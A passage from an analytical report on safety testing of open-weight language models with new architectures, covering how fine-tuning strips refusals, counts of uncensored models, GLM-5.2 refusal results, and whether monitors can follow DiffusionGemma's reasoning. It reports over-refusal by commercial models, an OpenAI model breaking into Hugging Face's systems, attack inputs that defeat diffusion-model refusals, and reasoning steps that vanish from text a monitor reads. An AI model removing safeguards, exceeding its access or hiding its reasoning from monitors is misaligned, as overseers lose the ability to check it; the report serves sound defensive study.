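More recent tests gave similar results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1 and excluded any result where tampering lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth, because a badly damaged model may be of little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one kind of tampering. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as vulnerable in a smaller trial. All of these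 are left-to-right transformers, but the earlier experiments on Dream and Zamba2 give no reason to think that other designs are harder to alter.

### Altered copies that anyone can download

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security company, counts 3,471 models that people altered to remove refusals and published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Others repackaged these models 8,164 times in compressed formats that are easier to run on ordinary computers. If Hugging Face deletes an altered model from its original page, the repackaged copies remain.

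People published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before an automated tool appeared in November 2025. In the four and a half months afterwards, they published about 338 a month.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models. It classified 25 per cent of them as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for hacking or fraud. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These figures measure how many applications are available, but not how many people use them or what harm results.

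*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, an earlier survey by Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), counted far more "uncensored" models, 11,598, but it included models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is an original base model with over 19 million downloads, and many people presumably downloaded it to build ordinary products. The survey also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, so at least some criminals are interested in them.

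Llama, Gemma, Mistral's models and Qwen account for roughly three quarters of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found. An experimental diffusion model with few users may never attract anyone to alter and repackage it, so most of its users would have the original, with whatever refusals it has. But someone seeking harmful help would have little reason to choose it over an altered copy of Qwen.

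### GLM-5.2 without any alteration

For some dangerous tasks, people have not needed an altered model at all. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In hacking, the gap between leading open and closed models had narrowed to the four to seven months mentioned earlier, from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

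CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the refusal training intact. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known ways around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which it had to work as an agent and develop exploits for software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

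The non-profit SaferAI found even fewer refusals. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. The two evaluations' hacking results may differ because an openly malicious request is easier for a model to recognise as harmful than a technical task with no stated purpose.

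CAISI did not test an altered version of GLM-5.2, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals. On the ten agent tasks, however, the model did not refuse, so an attacker would not have needed to alter it. OpenAI had also found no refusals when it tested gpt-oss on hacking. A red team that tried only openly malicious requests would have missed the missing refusals on CAISI's agent tasks.

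### The safety gap

To measure FAR.AI's "safety gap", the extra dangerous capability that a model has without its safeguards, testers would ideally ask truly dangerous questions and compare the model's answers with experts' answers. The researchers behind *The Safety Gap Toolkit* knew of no such test, and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. They estimated the capability from two simpler measurements:

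effective dangerous capability = knowledge × willingness.

Knowledge is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose questions relate to weapons and hacking but are harmless in themselves. Willingness is the share of openly dangerous questions the model answers instead of refusing.

FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. In biology, Llama's knowledge score rose with size from about 55 to about 85 per cent, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically complied with less than 5 per cent of harmful requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 per cent. Because larger models knew more, the gap in dangerous capability between the original and altered models widened with size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

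The table below is illustrative. The transformers' knowledge scores are roughly those of the smallest and largest Llama models. The diffusion model and all the willingness figures for released models are invented. Every model has a willingness of 95 per cent once someone removes its safeguards.

| Model | Knowledge | Willingness as released | Capability as released | Capability without safeguards | Safety gap |
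|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Large transformer | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Small diffusion model that refuses poorly | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Same diffusion model after red-teaming and retraining | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Red-teaming and retraining the diffusion model reduce what people can get by just asking from 0.22 to 0.01 but leave the altered model at 0.52, so the safety gap grows even though the released model is safer. Conversely, a developer could shrink the gap to almost nothing by releasing a model that never refuses. To decide whether the weights are too dangerous to publish, the developer should look at the capability without safeguards, not the size of the gap.

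The measure is rough. Random guessing would get a quarter of the WMDP questions right, so the formula overstates how much small models know. After a correction for guessing, the small transformer would know about 40 per cent of the material and the large one about 80 per cent. FAR.AI also warns that the formula may overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. In the Llama models, removing safeguards by fine-tuning usually made answers to ordinary questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though another method did not. Both families are ordinary transformers without tamper-resistant training.

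### Safeguards that last longer

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. How long safeguards last after release depends on their type, and someone trying to remove ordinary refusal training may need only minutes.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful uses. Researchers often measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, where each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues note that the designers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that independent testers have undone even the best defences within several hundred steps. Defences that withstand more fine-tuning tend to damage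 the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models, and no defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They also tested defended models that other researchers had published. One, trained with the TAR method, had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its score on a general knowledge test had fallen from about 45 to 18 per cent.

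Some defences did better against weak or accidental tampering. Against a much weaker attack, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Another method, CRL, gave a Llama model almost no protection against deliberate attacks, but after harmless fine-tuning the defended model scored 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended one. Such a defence could help a business that fine-tunes a model for its own use, even if a criminal can defeat it.

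Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter transformers from scratch. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, including biology relevant to weapons and a good deal of harmless science. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

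The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That was more than ten times what existing defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge either. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $136 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. A determined group could afford to train for much longer, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models would still resist.

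Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. Another defence stopped the model from using the passage, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. The tests measured factual knowledge related to biological threats, which is much less than an attacker would need to build a weapon.

Results outside this experiment are mixed. OpenAI's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking may be especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

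Even filtering that works may not offset a model's other improvements. Suppose a developer's last model scored 40 per cent on a hacking test, and its new model would score 90 per cent without filtering and 80 per cent with it. Filtering doubles the new model's failure rate from 10 to 20 per cent, but the model still scores twice as high as the old one.

### Which safeguards depend on architecture

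Architecture affects refusal training more than it affects filtering. In the diffusion experiments, models failed in ways that left-to-right models can't, although a model converted from another may keep some of the original's refusals.

How well tamper-resistant training works may also depend on architecture. Hossain and colleagues tested these defences only on left-to-right transformers, and a defence designed for such a model may fail if someone trains the model to fill in masked words. Converting a model to diffusion requires a long round of further training, which could take far more than several hundred steps. A developer who converts a tamper-resistant model should assume the resistance is gone until tests show otherwise.

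Filtering training data should carry over best to new architectures, because any model has trouble learning facts missing from its data. But O'Brien and colleagues tested it only on left-to-right transformers. A diffusion model can train on the same document many times with different words hidden, so it might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether models that learn more from the same data need stricter filtering. The developer of a converted model also has to know what was in the parent model's training data, because filtering only the conversion data would leave the parent's knowledge in place.

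A model's ability to use long texts could also matter. A filtered hybrid that accepts a million tokens could use several textbooks supplied by the user, while a pure state-space model that loses track of long texts would get less from them. The developer of a filtered long-context model should therefore test its dangerous knowledge both with and without relevant documents supplied.

### Does "removable" mean "not worth testing"?

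Testing refusals that can be removed is pointless only if everyone they could protect or restrain is dealing with an altered copy of the model. Refusals still help people who never alter it. Similarly, regulators require tests of childproof caps on medicine bottles, even though adults can open them, because the caps are meant for children.

Many people use open-weight models without modifying them. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. People who use apps built on these models depend on the models' own refusals, unless the app's developer has added protection. A small company that chose a diffusion model for its speed may not have added any.

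Businesses also need models that withstand hostile inputs. A company whose assistant reads its email has good reason to keep the safeguards, and a stranger who sends the assistant hidden commands can't change the company's copy of the weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked the model. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

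The best reason for architecture-specific red-teaming of open-weight models is that a stranger can put text in a document that makes a hybrid model forget its instructions. This danger exists regardless of how cheaply refusals can be removed. Testing the model alone would still miss some risks. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do.

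Accidental harm is another reason to test. Henderson and colleagues give the example of someone who fine-tunes a model for a school app without realising that this also removes its safety measures. Before release, a developer could fine-tune its model on a few ordinary datasets, repeat the refusal tests and publish the change. If the share of harmful answers rose from 2 to 6 per cent for a transformer but from 2 to 30 per cent for a diffusion model, a school's software supplier would want to know, and the usual test of the released model would not reveal the difference.

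A model can also refuse too much. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. According to The Next Web, the company used GLM-5.2 instead. A red team should count refusals of legitimate work as failures too, or a model that refuses everything will score well.

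These benefits do little to restrain a determined misuser, who can download an altered copy or use a capable model that doesn't refuse the task. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models also help defenders, since a system that stops one attack can protect many other organisations. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos concludes that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all, which is the right focus for the most serious harms.

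If a developer can't afford every test and its experimental model is far weaker than the open-weight models people already have, it should first test how the model handles hostile inputs and ordinary fine-tuning, because a worst-case capability test will probably reveal little. As the model approaches the strongest open-weight models, the worst-case test should come first.

### Evidence that would settle it

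How much refusals reduce deliberate misuse depends largely on how much of that misuse involves unaltered models. As a simple estimate,

share of misuse prevented = u × r × (1 − s),

where u is the share of misuse that involves unaltered models, r is the share of those attempts that better refusals would block, and s is the share of blocked people who switch to an altered model and succeed. If u is 60 per cent and both r and s are 50 per cent, better refusals prevent 15 per cent of misuse. If u is only 10 per cent, they prevent 2.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones for language models.

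Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The closest evidence for language models covers services rather than incidents of misuse. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web-based AI applications and found that 52 used uncensored models, but they did not measure how often people misused the other 136.

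Better evidence would have to come from actual cases. Companies that run open-weight models for customers could compare confirmed misuse of original and altered versions. Police who find a model on a suspect's computer could check whether someone had altered it, and Casper and colleagues describe methods that can infer a model's ancestry from its weights. Investigators should report each kind of harm separately, because a combined total could hide one serious attempt to make a weapon among thousands of fraudulent emails.

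## What tests built for left-to-right transformers miss

Red-teaming can protect people who use an unaltered model only if it finds the model's failures. Most safety tests use only a model's input and output text, so they run on any architecture, but they can still miss inputs and settings that left-to-right models don't have. Tests that use a model's probabilities or internal activity have to be adapted for diffusion models, and some no longer measure the same thing. DiffusionGemma is the best-documented example. Google has published a lot about its speed, its abilities and how well people can follow its computation, but very little about how reliably it refuses harmful requests.

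### What each kind of test assumes

| Kind of test | What it relies on | On diffusion models | On state-space and hybrid models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and requests | Text in, text out | Runs unchanged, but for one sampler at a time | Runs unchanged |
| Judges that look for refusal phrases | Opening words that settle the rest of the answer | Misleading; needs a judge that reads the whole answer | Works as well as on a transformer |
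| Attack suites and benchmarks that use probabilities | A probability for each next token | Needs adapting, and the probability of an answer loses its single meaning | Runs unchanged |
| Internal probes | A known place in the network to read | Needs refitting and a choice of pass | Needs refitting; tools that read attention have nothing to read in other layers |
| Reasoning monitors | Written reasoning that reflects the computation | Runs, but can miss words that disappear between passes | Runs, but might miss what the running state carries |

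The first kind of test is the easiest to reuse. According to Hugging Face's documentation, developers should be able to swap DiffusionGemma directly into an app that already uses another text model. A tester can likewise run it on an existing set of 1,000 harmful requests and get a valid score for those requests and the sampler used. The score won't cover inputs that only diffusion models accept, and such inputs raised the average attack success rate on Dream from 3 to 99 per cent. Testers also need to repeat each request, because DiffusionGemma starts each canvas from random tokens and two runs can end differently. With an autoregressive model, they often avoid this variation by making the model choose the most likely token every time, so that the same request should get the same answer.

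Methods for judging answers cause more trouble than the requests do. A quick way to count refusals is to check whether an answer opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Yusuf and colleagues compared this method with WildGuard, a classifier that reads the request and the whole answer. They used 200 unsafe requests from XSTest and the variant of their defence that begins with full safety-aware denoising.

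| Model | Refusals according to opening phrases | Refusals according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 53.5% | 97.5% |
| Dream | 69.5% | 91.5% |

The models still refused most of the time, but in words the phrase list didn't contain. A tester relying on the list would have concluded that LLaDA failed to refuse almost half the requests.

Mistaking a harmful answer for a refusal is more dangerous than the reverse. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a model with safety training apologised, declined, and then supplied the steps anyway, which autoregressive models seldom do. A phrase list would count that answer as a refusal, so they used judges that read complete answers and had people check a sample under the same rule.

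### Why an answer no longer has one probability

Some multiple-choice benchmarks and automated attack suites depend on the probability a model assigns to a particular answer. A diffusion model has no single exact figure for this, because it can reach the same answer by several routes that can give different probabilities. For example, a masked diffusion model could fill in either word of a two-word answer first.

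| Route | Calculation | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First word, then second | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Second word, then first | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Both on the same pass | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |

A perfectly consistent model would give the same result for the first two routes, but training doesn't guarantee that. The third differs because the model chooses both words in the same pass, without seeing its choice for the other. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, choosing words independently in this way can occasionally produce conflicting grammar. A tester can average over many routes, but the resulting estimate depends on which routes the tester included.

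Hugging Face's standard function for running DiffusionGemma returns the finished text but leaves the fields for token scores and internal activity empty. A test suite that needs these values will not work until someone rewrites part of it. Testers who have the weights can collect the values by running the network directly.

Testers can also load the weights into the ordinary Gemma 4 program, run the suite with left-to-right generation, and then retry any successful attacks in diffusion mode. This reuses existing tools with little extra work, but it would miss attacks that work only in diffusion mode.

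### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads one thing from a model's internal activity, such as whether the user's request is harmful. DiffusionGemma processes the request once, from left to right, before it starts on the canvas, so a probe that reads the request should carry over from Gemma 4 with some refitting, though nobody appears to have published a test of this. A probe that reads the answer is harder to adapt, because its designer has to choose among up to 48 successive versions of each position.

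Other tools may need more than refitting. The logit lens translates a model's internal activity into the words it most resembles. Engels and colleagues found it useful for the states DiffusionGemma passes from one denoising step to the next, but struggled to make it work well on the layers in between. They suggest a version with extra training might do better.

Bosco and Srinivasan's work on refusal signals suggests that refitting is often enough for state-space and hybrid models. Engels and colleagues also mention earlier research in which a standard method for tracing a model's computation worked on Mamba.

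### What Google has reported about DiffusionGemma's safety

Google writes in the model card that DiffusionGemma "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". The company used automated tests and human evaluators to look for sexual abuse of children, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. It ran all the tests without safety filters. The card reports "minimal policy violations", major improvements over earlier generations of Gemma, and few unjustified refusals. It gives no rates and doesn't name the attacks, judges or sampler.

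Much of this wording matches the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. Both documents state that the results held "across all model sizes", although Gemma 4 has five sizes and DiffusionGemma has only one, so Google evidently adapted the earlier text. The card compares DiffusionGemma by name with Gemma 3, so Google probably tested the new model separately, but readers can't tell which findings came from those tests.

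The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* contains no safety results. Its main text covers training, speed and ability, and its seven appendices cover matters such as prompt formats and the speed of a competing model. The report gives helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction-following as examples of the final training stage's aims, so Google may also have trained the model to refuse harmful requests. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model for its own customers, lists the testing data as "Undisclosed" in its model card.

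Google may have done far more testing than it has published. Companies have reasons to keep a red team's findings private, especially if they describe working attacks. However, it is unclear whether "the same" tests included any aimed at diffusion. Google's main Gemini models write from left to right, so a literally identical set of tests would include none. Google could have developed suitable tests for its earlier diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion.

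The company documented its capability tests much more precisely than its safety tests. In the model card, it reports that the benchmark scores come from the recommended sampler, and it gives that sampler's maximum number of passes, its temperatures, and its rules for accepting tokens and stopping. It could have added the same details to the safety results in a few lines without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

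### Which modes and settings a safety result covers

DiffusionGemma can write by diffusion or from left to right, and in either case it can reason in writing first or answer immediately. Google scored its abilities in all four modes. The last column below is an estimate of how long one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, would take to answer 1,000 requests one after another, based on the average speeds and answer lengths in the technical report.

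| Mode | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Questions with images (MMMU Pro) | Time for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, with reasoning | 69.1 | 69.1 | 54.3 | 45 minutes |
| Diffusion, without reasoning | 50.8 | 60.6 | 66.0 | 9 minutes |
| Left to right, with reasoning | 84.2 | 71.4 | 63.3 | 7.1 hours |
| Left to right, without reasoning | 57.5 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 1.4 hours |

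Mathematics scores differ by 33 points between the best and worst modes. Refusal rates might vary as widely or hardly at all, and Google hasn't published a comparison. Generating the answers for such a comparison would take less than ten hours on a single processor, and much less if it handled many requests at once. Judging the answers and developing good attacks would take more resources.

A safety test could also go wrong if the model formats its output incorrectly. DiffusionGemma scored 12 points lower on image tests when it reasoned first, which Google attributes to a formatting fault it found too late to fix before release. The model sometimes left out the marker that ends its reasoning, even when the reasoning was correct. Many safety tests discard the reasoning and send only the final answer to a judge. If the marker is missing, the program might send the judge nothing, and an empty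 answer would count as harmless even if the reasoning contained dangerous instructions.

Users can also change the sampler. Hugging Face's documentation lists six settings: the maximum number of passes, the limit on uncertainty when accepting tokens, the first and last temperatures, and two thresholds for stopping early. Testing only three values of each would mean 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Autoregressive models have adjustable samplers too, but the technical report describes a far wider range of possible samplers for diffusion models.

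These settings can drastically change a model's output. After the first stage of training, DiffusionGemma reasoned well when allowed up to 192 passes. When limited to 48, it often began a correct argument but then repeated a single symbol until it ran out of room, without giving an answer. The second stage trained it to work in fewer passes. The released model improves steadily up to 48 passes and gains little from more, although it still repeats itself in rare cases.

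Nobody has published a study of how DiffusionGemma's refusals respond to such changes. In Mo and colleagues' experiments on other diffusion models, changing the order of writing hardly affected refusals of plain requests, but longer answers were less safe. Testers should therefore vary the length of the answer as well as the sampler. They can't test every combination, but they can test the recommended settings and a few extreme ones. They should report these settings with the attack success rate so that a business can tell whether the figure applies to the way it runs the model.

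Fine-tuning creates further versions of a model. Google released a fine-tuning toolkit with DiffusionGemma and demonstrated it on Sudoku. The original model solved no puzzles. After training that adjusted about 8 million parameters on two graphics processors, it solved 84.4 per cent, and the average number of passes fell from about 41 to 11, so fine-tuning had changed how the model denoised as well as what it could do. Within weeks of the release, outside developers had adapted the model for speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports. A refusal score measured on the original model may not apply to those versions.

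### How much DiffusionGemma could compute out of sight

Google DeepMind published one thorough test designed for the new architecture. In June 2026, the month of DiffusionGemma's release, Engels and colleagues reported how well people can follow the model's computation. They first calculated its opaque serial depth by treating the whole computation as a network of simple operations and measuring the longest path that avoids every point people can read.

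Each token Gemma 4 writes is a point in its computation that testers can read. How much of DiffusionGemma's computation they can read depends largely on whether the states between passes also count as readable.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with the parent model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters (the parent) | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between passes are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
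| DiffusionGemma, if they are not, with 48 passes | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The highest figure is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma normally stops after 12 to 16 passes. Its two figures differ by 584,445 over 47 extra passes, so each pass adds about 12,400. At that rate, the depth would be about 8 times the parent's after 12 passes and about 10 times after 16. Engels and colleagues similarly estimate that the usual depth is about a third of the maximum.

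The measure describes how much computation a model could do in sequence without showing it, not whether the model uses that capacity or for what. The numbers also depend on the program that calculates them. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, has a depth of only 13,750, well below that of the 26-billion-parameter model, in large part because the program counts a sorting operation in the smaller model's mixture-of-experts layers. This operation makes the smaller model run more efficiently but adds nothing to its reasoning. DiffusionGemma and its parent both have these layers, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with a model of a different design.

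### Can people read the states between passes?

To justify the lower figure, Engels and colleagues had to show that the states between passes contain little beyond readable words. Anyone can read the canvas of tokens. The harder part is the blend of likely words at each position, a list of numbers that the model calculates as

s = Σ p(w) · e(w),

where p(w) is the probability it gives to word w and e(w) is the list of numbers that represents that word. Suppose the model gives "ferry" a probability of 0.60 and "train" 0.30, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over the other 262,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary. Most of s then comes from "ferry" and "train". But the pattern of tiny probabilities could in principle carry information that nobody would recognise.

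The researchers removed that pattern. In one version, they kept every word with a probability of at least 3 per cent and split the remaining probability equally among the others. "Ferry" and "train" would keep their probabilities, and any information carried by the probabilities of the other words would be lost. In a second version, they kept the eight most likely words at each position. They applied the change at every position on every pass, and in both versions the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, programming and science. If it had relied on the discarded information for these tasks, its scores should have fallen.

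They then checked what the remaining words were by having the model answer 800 prompts from real conversations, with all 48 passes and up to four canvases per answer. They counted a word as explained if it matched, or closely resembled, the final word at its own position or at one within ten places. With the 3 per cent threshold, more than 85 per cent of the words were explained even on the first passes, so the words were mostly guesses about the finished text.

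Keeping eight words gave a less clear result. Late in the process, the model is nearly certain of one word, and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues think those seven are probably noise but can't rule out that they carry hidden information, so the 3 per cent version is the better evidence.

The experiment makes a good case that DiffusionGemma doesn't need unreadable states for ordinary difficult problems. It doesn't rule out that the unmodified model sometimes uses them, and because the scores are averages over many questions, particular problems could still depend on them. None of the benchmarks gave the model a reason to hide anything. Engels and colleagues describe their argument as not airtight. A state made of readable words can still mislead, just as ordinary written reasoning can.

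### How well monitors did

Engels and colleagues next tested monitorability directly, using tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In the most common kind, testers add something to a question, such as a hint at the answer. If the model's answer changes, they check whether a monitor can detect from what the model wrote whether the addition influenced it. Another kind uses problems that require a known theorem and checks whether the monitor can find it in the reasoning. A third looks for signs of misbehaviour, such as lying about having completed a task.

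DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores, but only six of the 12 sets of questions allowed a comparison. In five of the other six, at least one of the models reacted too little to the added material. In the last, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so the monitor had nothing to catch.

| What the test examines | Sets that allowed a comparison | Sets that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hints in mathematics and science questions | 3 | 1 |
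| Going along with the user's moral opinion | 1 | 2 |
| Advice that changes with the user's background | 0 | 1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers about dangerous subjects | 0 | 1 |
| Theorems that a solution requires | 2 | 0 |
| Lying about a task the model could not do | 0 | 1 |

The two sets closest to deception are both in the last column, so the finding that the models are similarly monitorable comes mainly from the sets on hints and theorems. Those sets give useful evidence about whether the models' reasoning is readable, but weaker evidence about whether a monitor would catch either model trying to deceive someone.

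DiffusionGemma's scores may understate how readable its reasoning is for a given length, because it wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 in every set and earlier research found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. But its answers ran over many canvases, and it completes one canvas before it starts the next, so over a long answer it behaves partly like a left-to-right model. Reasoning that fits inside a single canvas of 256 tokens could be less visible, and the study did not test this separately.

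### Steps that vanish from the finished text

The researchers also looked for ways of reasoning that autoregressive models can't use. They saw DiffusionGemma correct an early answer after working out the reasoning, as it did in Google's arithmetic example. When they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, it kept one-digit and two-digit answers as candidates at the same time, shifting the rest of the sentence by one place to fit each.

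In an example that matters more for monitoring, Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the number, used it to work out later ones, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the number did not appear in the finished text.

The puzzle is harmless, but it shows that a necessary step can appear during denoising and be absent from the text that a monitor would normally read. The remedy is to have the monitor read the drafts too, which Hugging Face's software can display. For a 256-token canvas that takes 12 passes, the monitor would read 12 × 256 = 3,072 tokens instead of 256. Engels and colleagues warn that this would be considerably more expensive, and they haven't tried it in a working product.

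Their findings may not hold for later models. DiffusionGemma uses the representations of actual words to calculate the numbers it passes forward, which probably helps keep those numbers readable. A future model might not do this. Developers might also use much larger canvases, so that a whole argument fits inside one, or do much more reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result.

### What the study adds to the case for testing

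The transparency study is the best evidence so far that a developer can test for a danger specific to a new architecture at about the time of release. The researchers had an advantage because they worked at Google DeepMind and some of them had helped build the model. But outsiders can check most of the work, because the weights, the program that calculates depth and the monitorability tests are all public. The depth calculation alone would have looked alarming, but the experiments on the states between passes made the overall result largely reassuring.

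The test of whether DiffusionGemma's reasoning is readable did not cover misuse. A model can reason in readable English while it helps someone commit a crime, and a criminal who runs a private copy has no reason to monitor it. Readable reasoning mainly helps people who want to supervise their own copy, such as a company that uses the model as an agent. DiffusionGemma's developers have therefore answered one architecture-specific question in detail but published only a general statement on the other, which is how well the model's refusals hold up when it writes by diffusion.

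### Which gaps researchers have demonstrated

| What an ordinary test could miss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers to inputs that only diffusion models accept | Demonstrated repeatedly on research models, with much less evidence for commercial ones |
| Refusals, or harmful answers, that a list of opening phrases misclassifies | Demonstrated on research diffusion models |
| Text that makes a model with a running state lose earlier information | Demonstrated for retrieval and hijacking, but not for refusals |
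| Reasoning steps that vanish before a diffusion model finishes writing | Demonstrated on DiffusionGemma, in a harmless puzzle |
| Different refusal rates in DiffusionGemma's four modes | Plausible, with no published comparison |
| Refusals that fail under an unusual DiffusionGemma sampler | Plausible; changing the order had little effect on plain requests to other models |
| Deception hidden within one canvas | Plausible, but untested |
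| Deception hidden in a running state | Plausible in principle, with no demonstrated case |

The first three gaps already justify changing the tests that developers run on these models. The fourth justifies saving the drafts when testing a diffusion model's reasoning. Two of the plausible gaps, which concern DiffusionGemma's modes and samplers, would be easy to investigate because anyone can download the model and send it the same requests under different settings. The possibilities involving deception are harder to test because researchers would first need a model that has something to hide. Engels and colleagues propose training a copy of DiffusionGemma to plan during denoising and leave the plan out of its final answer.

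## Can a workable requirement be written?

Researchers have found failures specific enough to test for, such as harmful answers to inputs that only diffusion models accept. To require such tests, a regulator would need criteria for which releases must be tested and a test plan that a small laboratory could complete. Several organisations have published parts of both.

### Three possible triggers

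The simplest rule would list the architectures that trigger testing, such as diffusion, state-space and hybrid models. Developers would know at once whether it applied to them, but the list would soon be out of date. It would cover every new hybrid from NVIDIA, even one with the same design as the last, and miss a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token.

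A rule could instead compare each new model with one that has already passed a full assessment. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does this when it decides which models can have lighter duties. The reference model must have completed the whole assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared, and the developer must allow a wide safety margin for anything uncertain. A rule for new architectures could replace the Code's general wording about known differences with concrete questions:

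1. Does the model accept a kind of input that the reference model can't?
2. Can users change the order in which it writes, or have it revise text, in ways the reference model doesn't allow?
3. Does it carry information forward in a new form, or discard information the reference model would keep?

For each "yes", the developer would have to test only that difference. An attention variant that does the same calculation faster would get three "no" answers and need no new tests. If the variant drops most of the older text to save memory, the third answer would be "yes", and the developer would test whether the model still follows its instructions after a long document.

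The remaining option is a capability floor like the one in Redwood Research's proposal, which exempts weaker models whatever their design. Checking a model against a floor need not cost much. *PACE* (2026) predicts scores on four agent benchmarks from cheaper tests, with an average error under 4 per cent and at less than 1 per cent of the cost of running the full benchmarks. Its predictions are based on how existing models behave, so a developer should leave a margin for error when using it on an unfamiliar design.

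| Change | Named list | Test of difference | Capability floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster attention, same calculation | Not covered | No new tests | Covered only if the model is strong |
| Second model with the same hybrid design | Covered again | No new tests | Covered only if the model is strong |
| Hybrid with a new kind of memory layer | Covered | Memory tests | Covered only if the model is strong |
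| Transformer converted to diffusion | Covered | Tests for all three differences | Covered only if the model is strong |
| Looped transformer | Missed until someone updates the list | Monitorability tests | Covered only if the model is strong |

### Measuring hidden computation

For the third question, a regulator might want a number, such as opaque serial depth. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues put it at roughly

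depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The table applies this to an invented model with 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens.

| Version of the model | Approximate depth | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,936 | – |
| Every layer attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens | 3,696 | −6% |
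| Twice as wide | 4,128 | +5% |
| Runs all its layers twice for each token | 7,872 | +100% |
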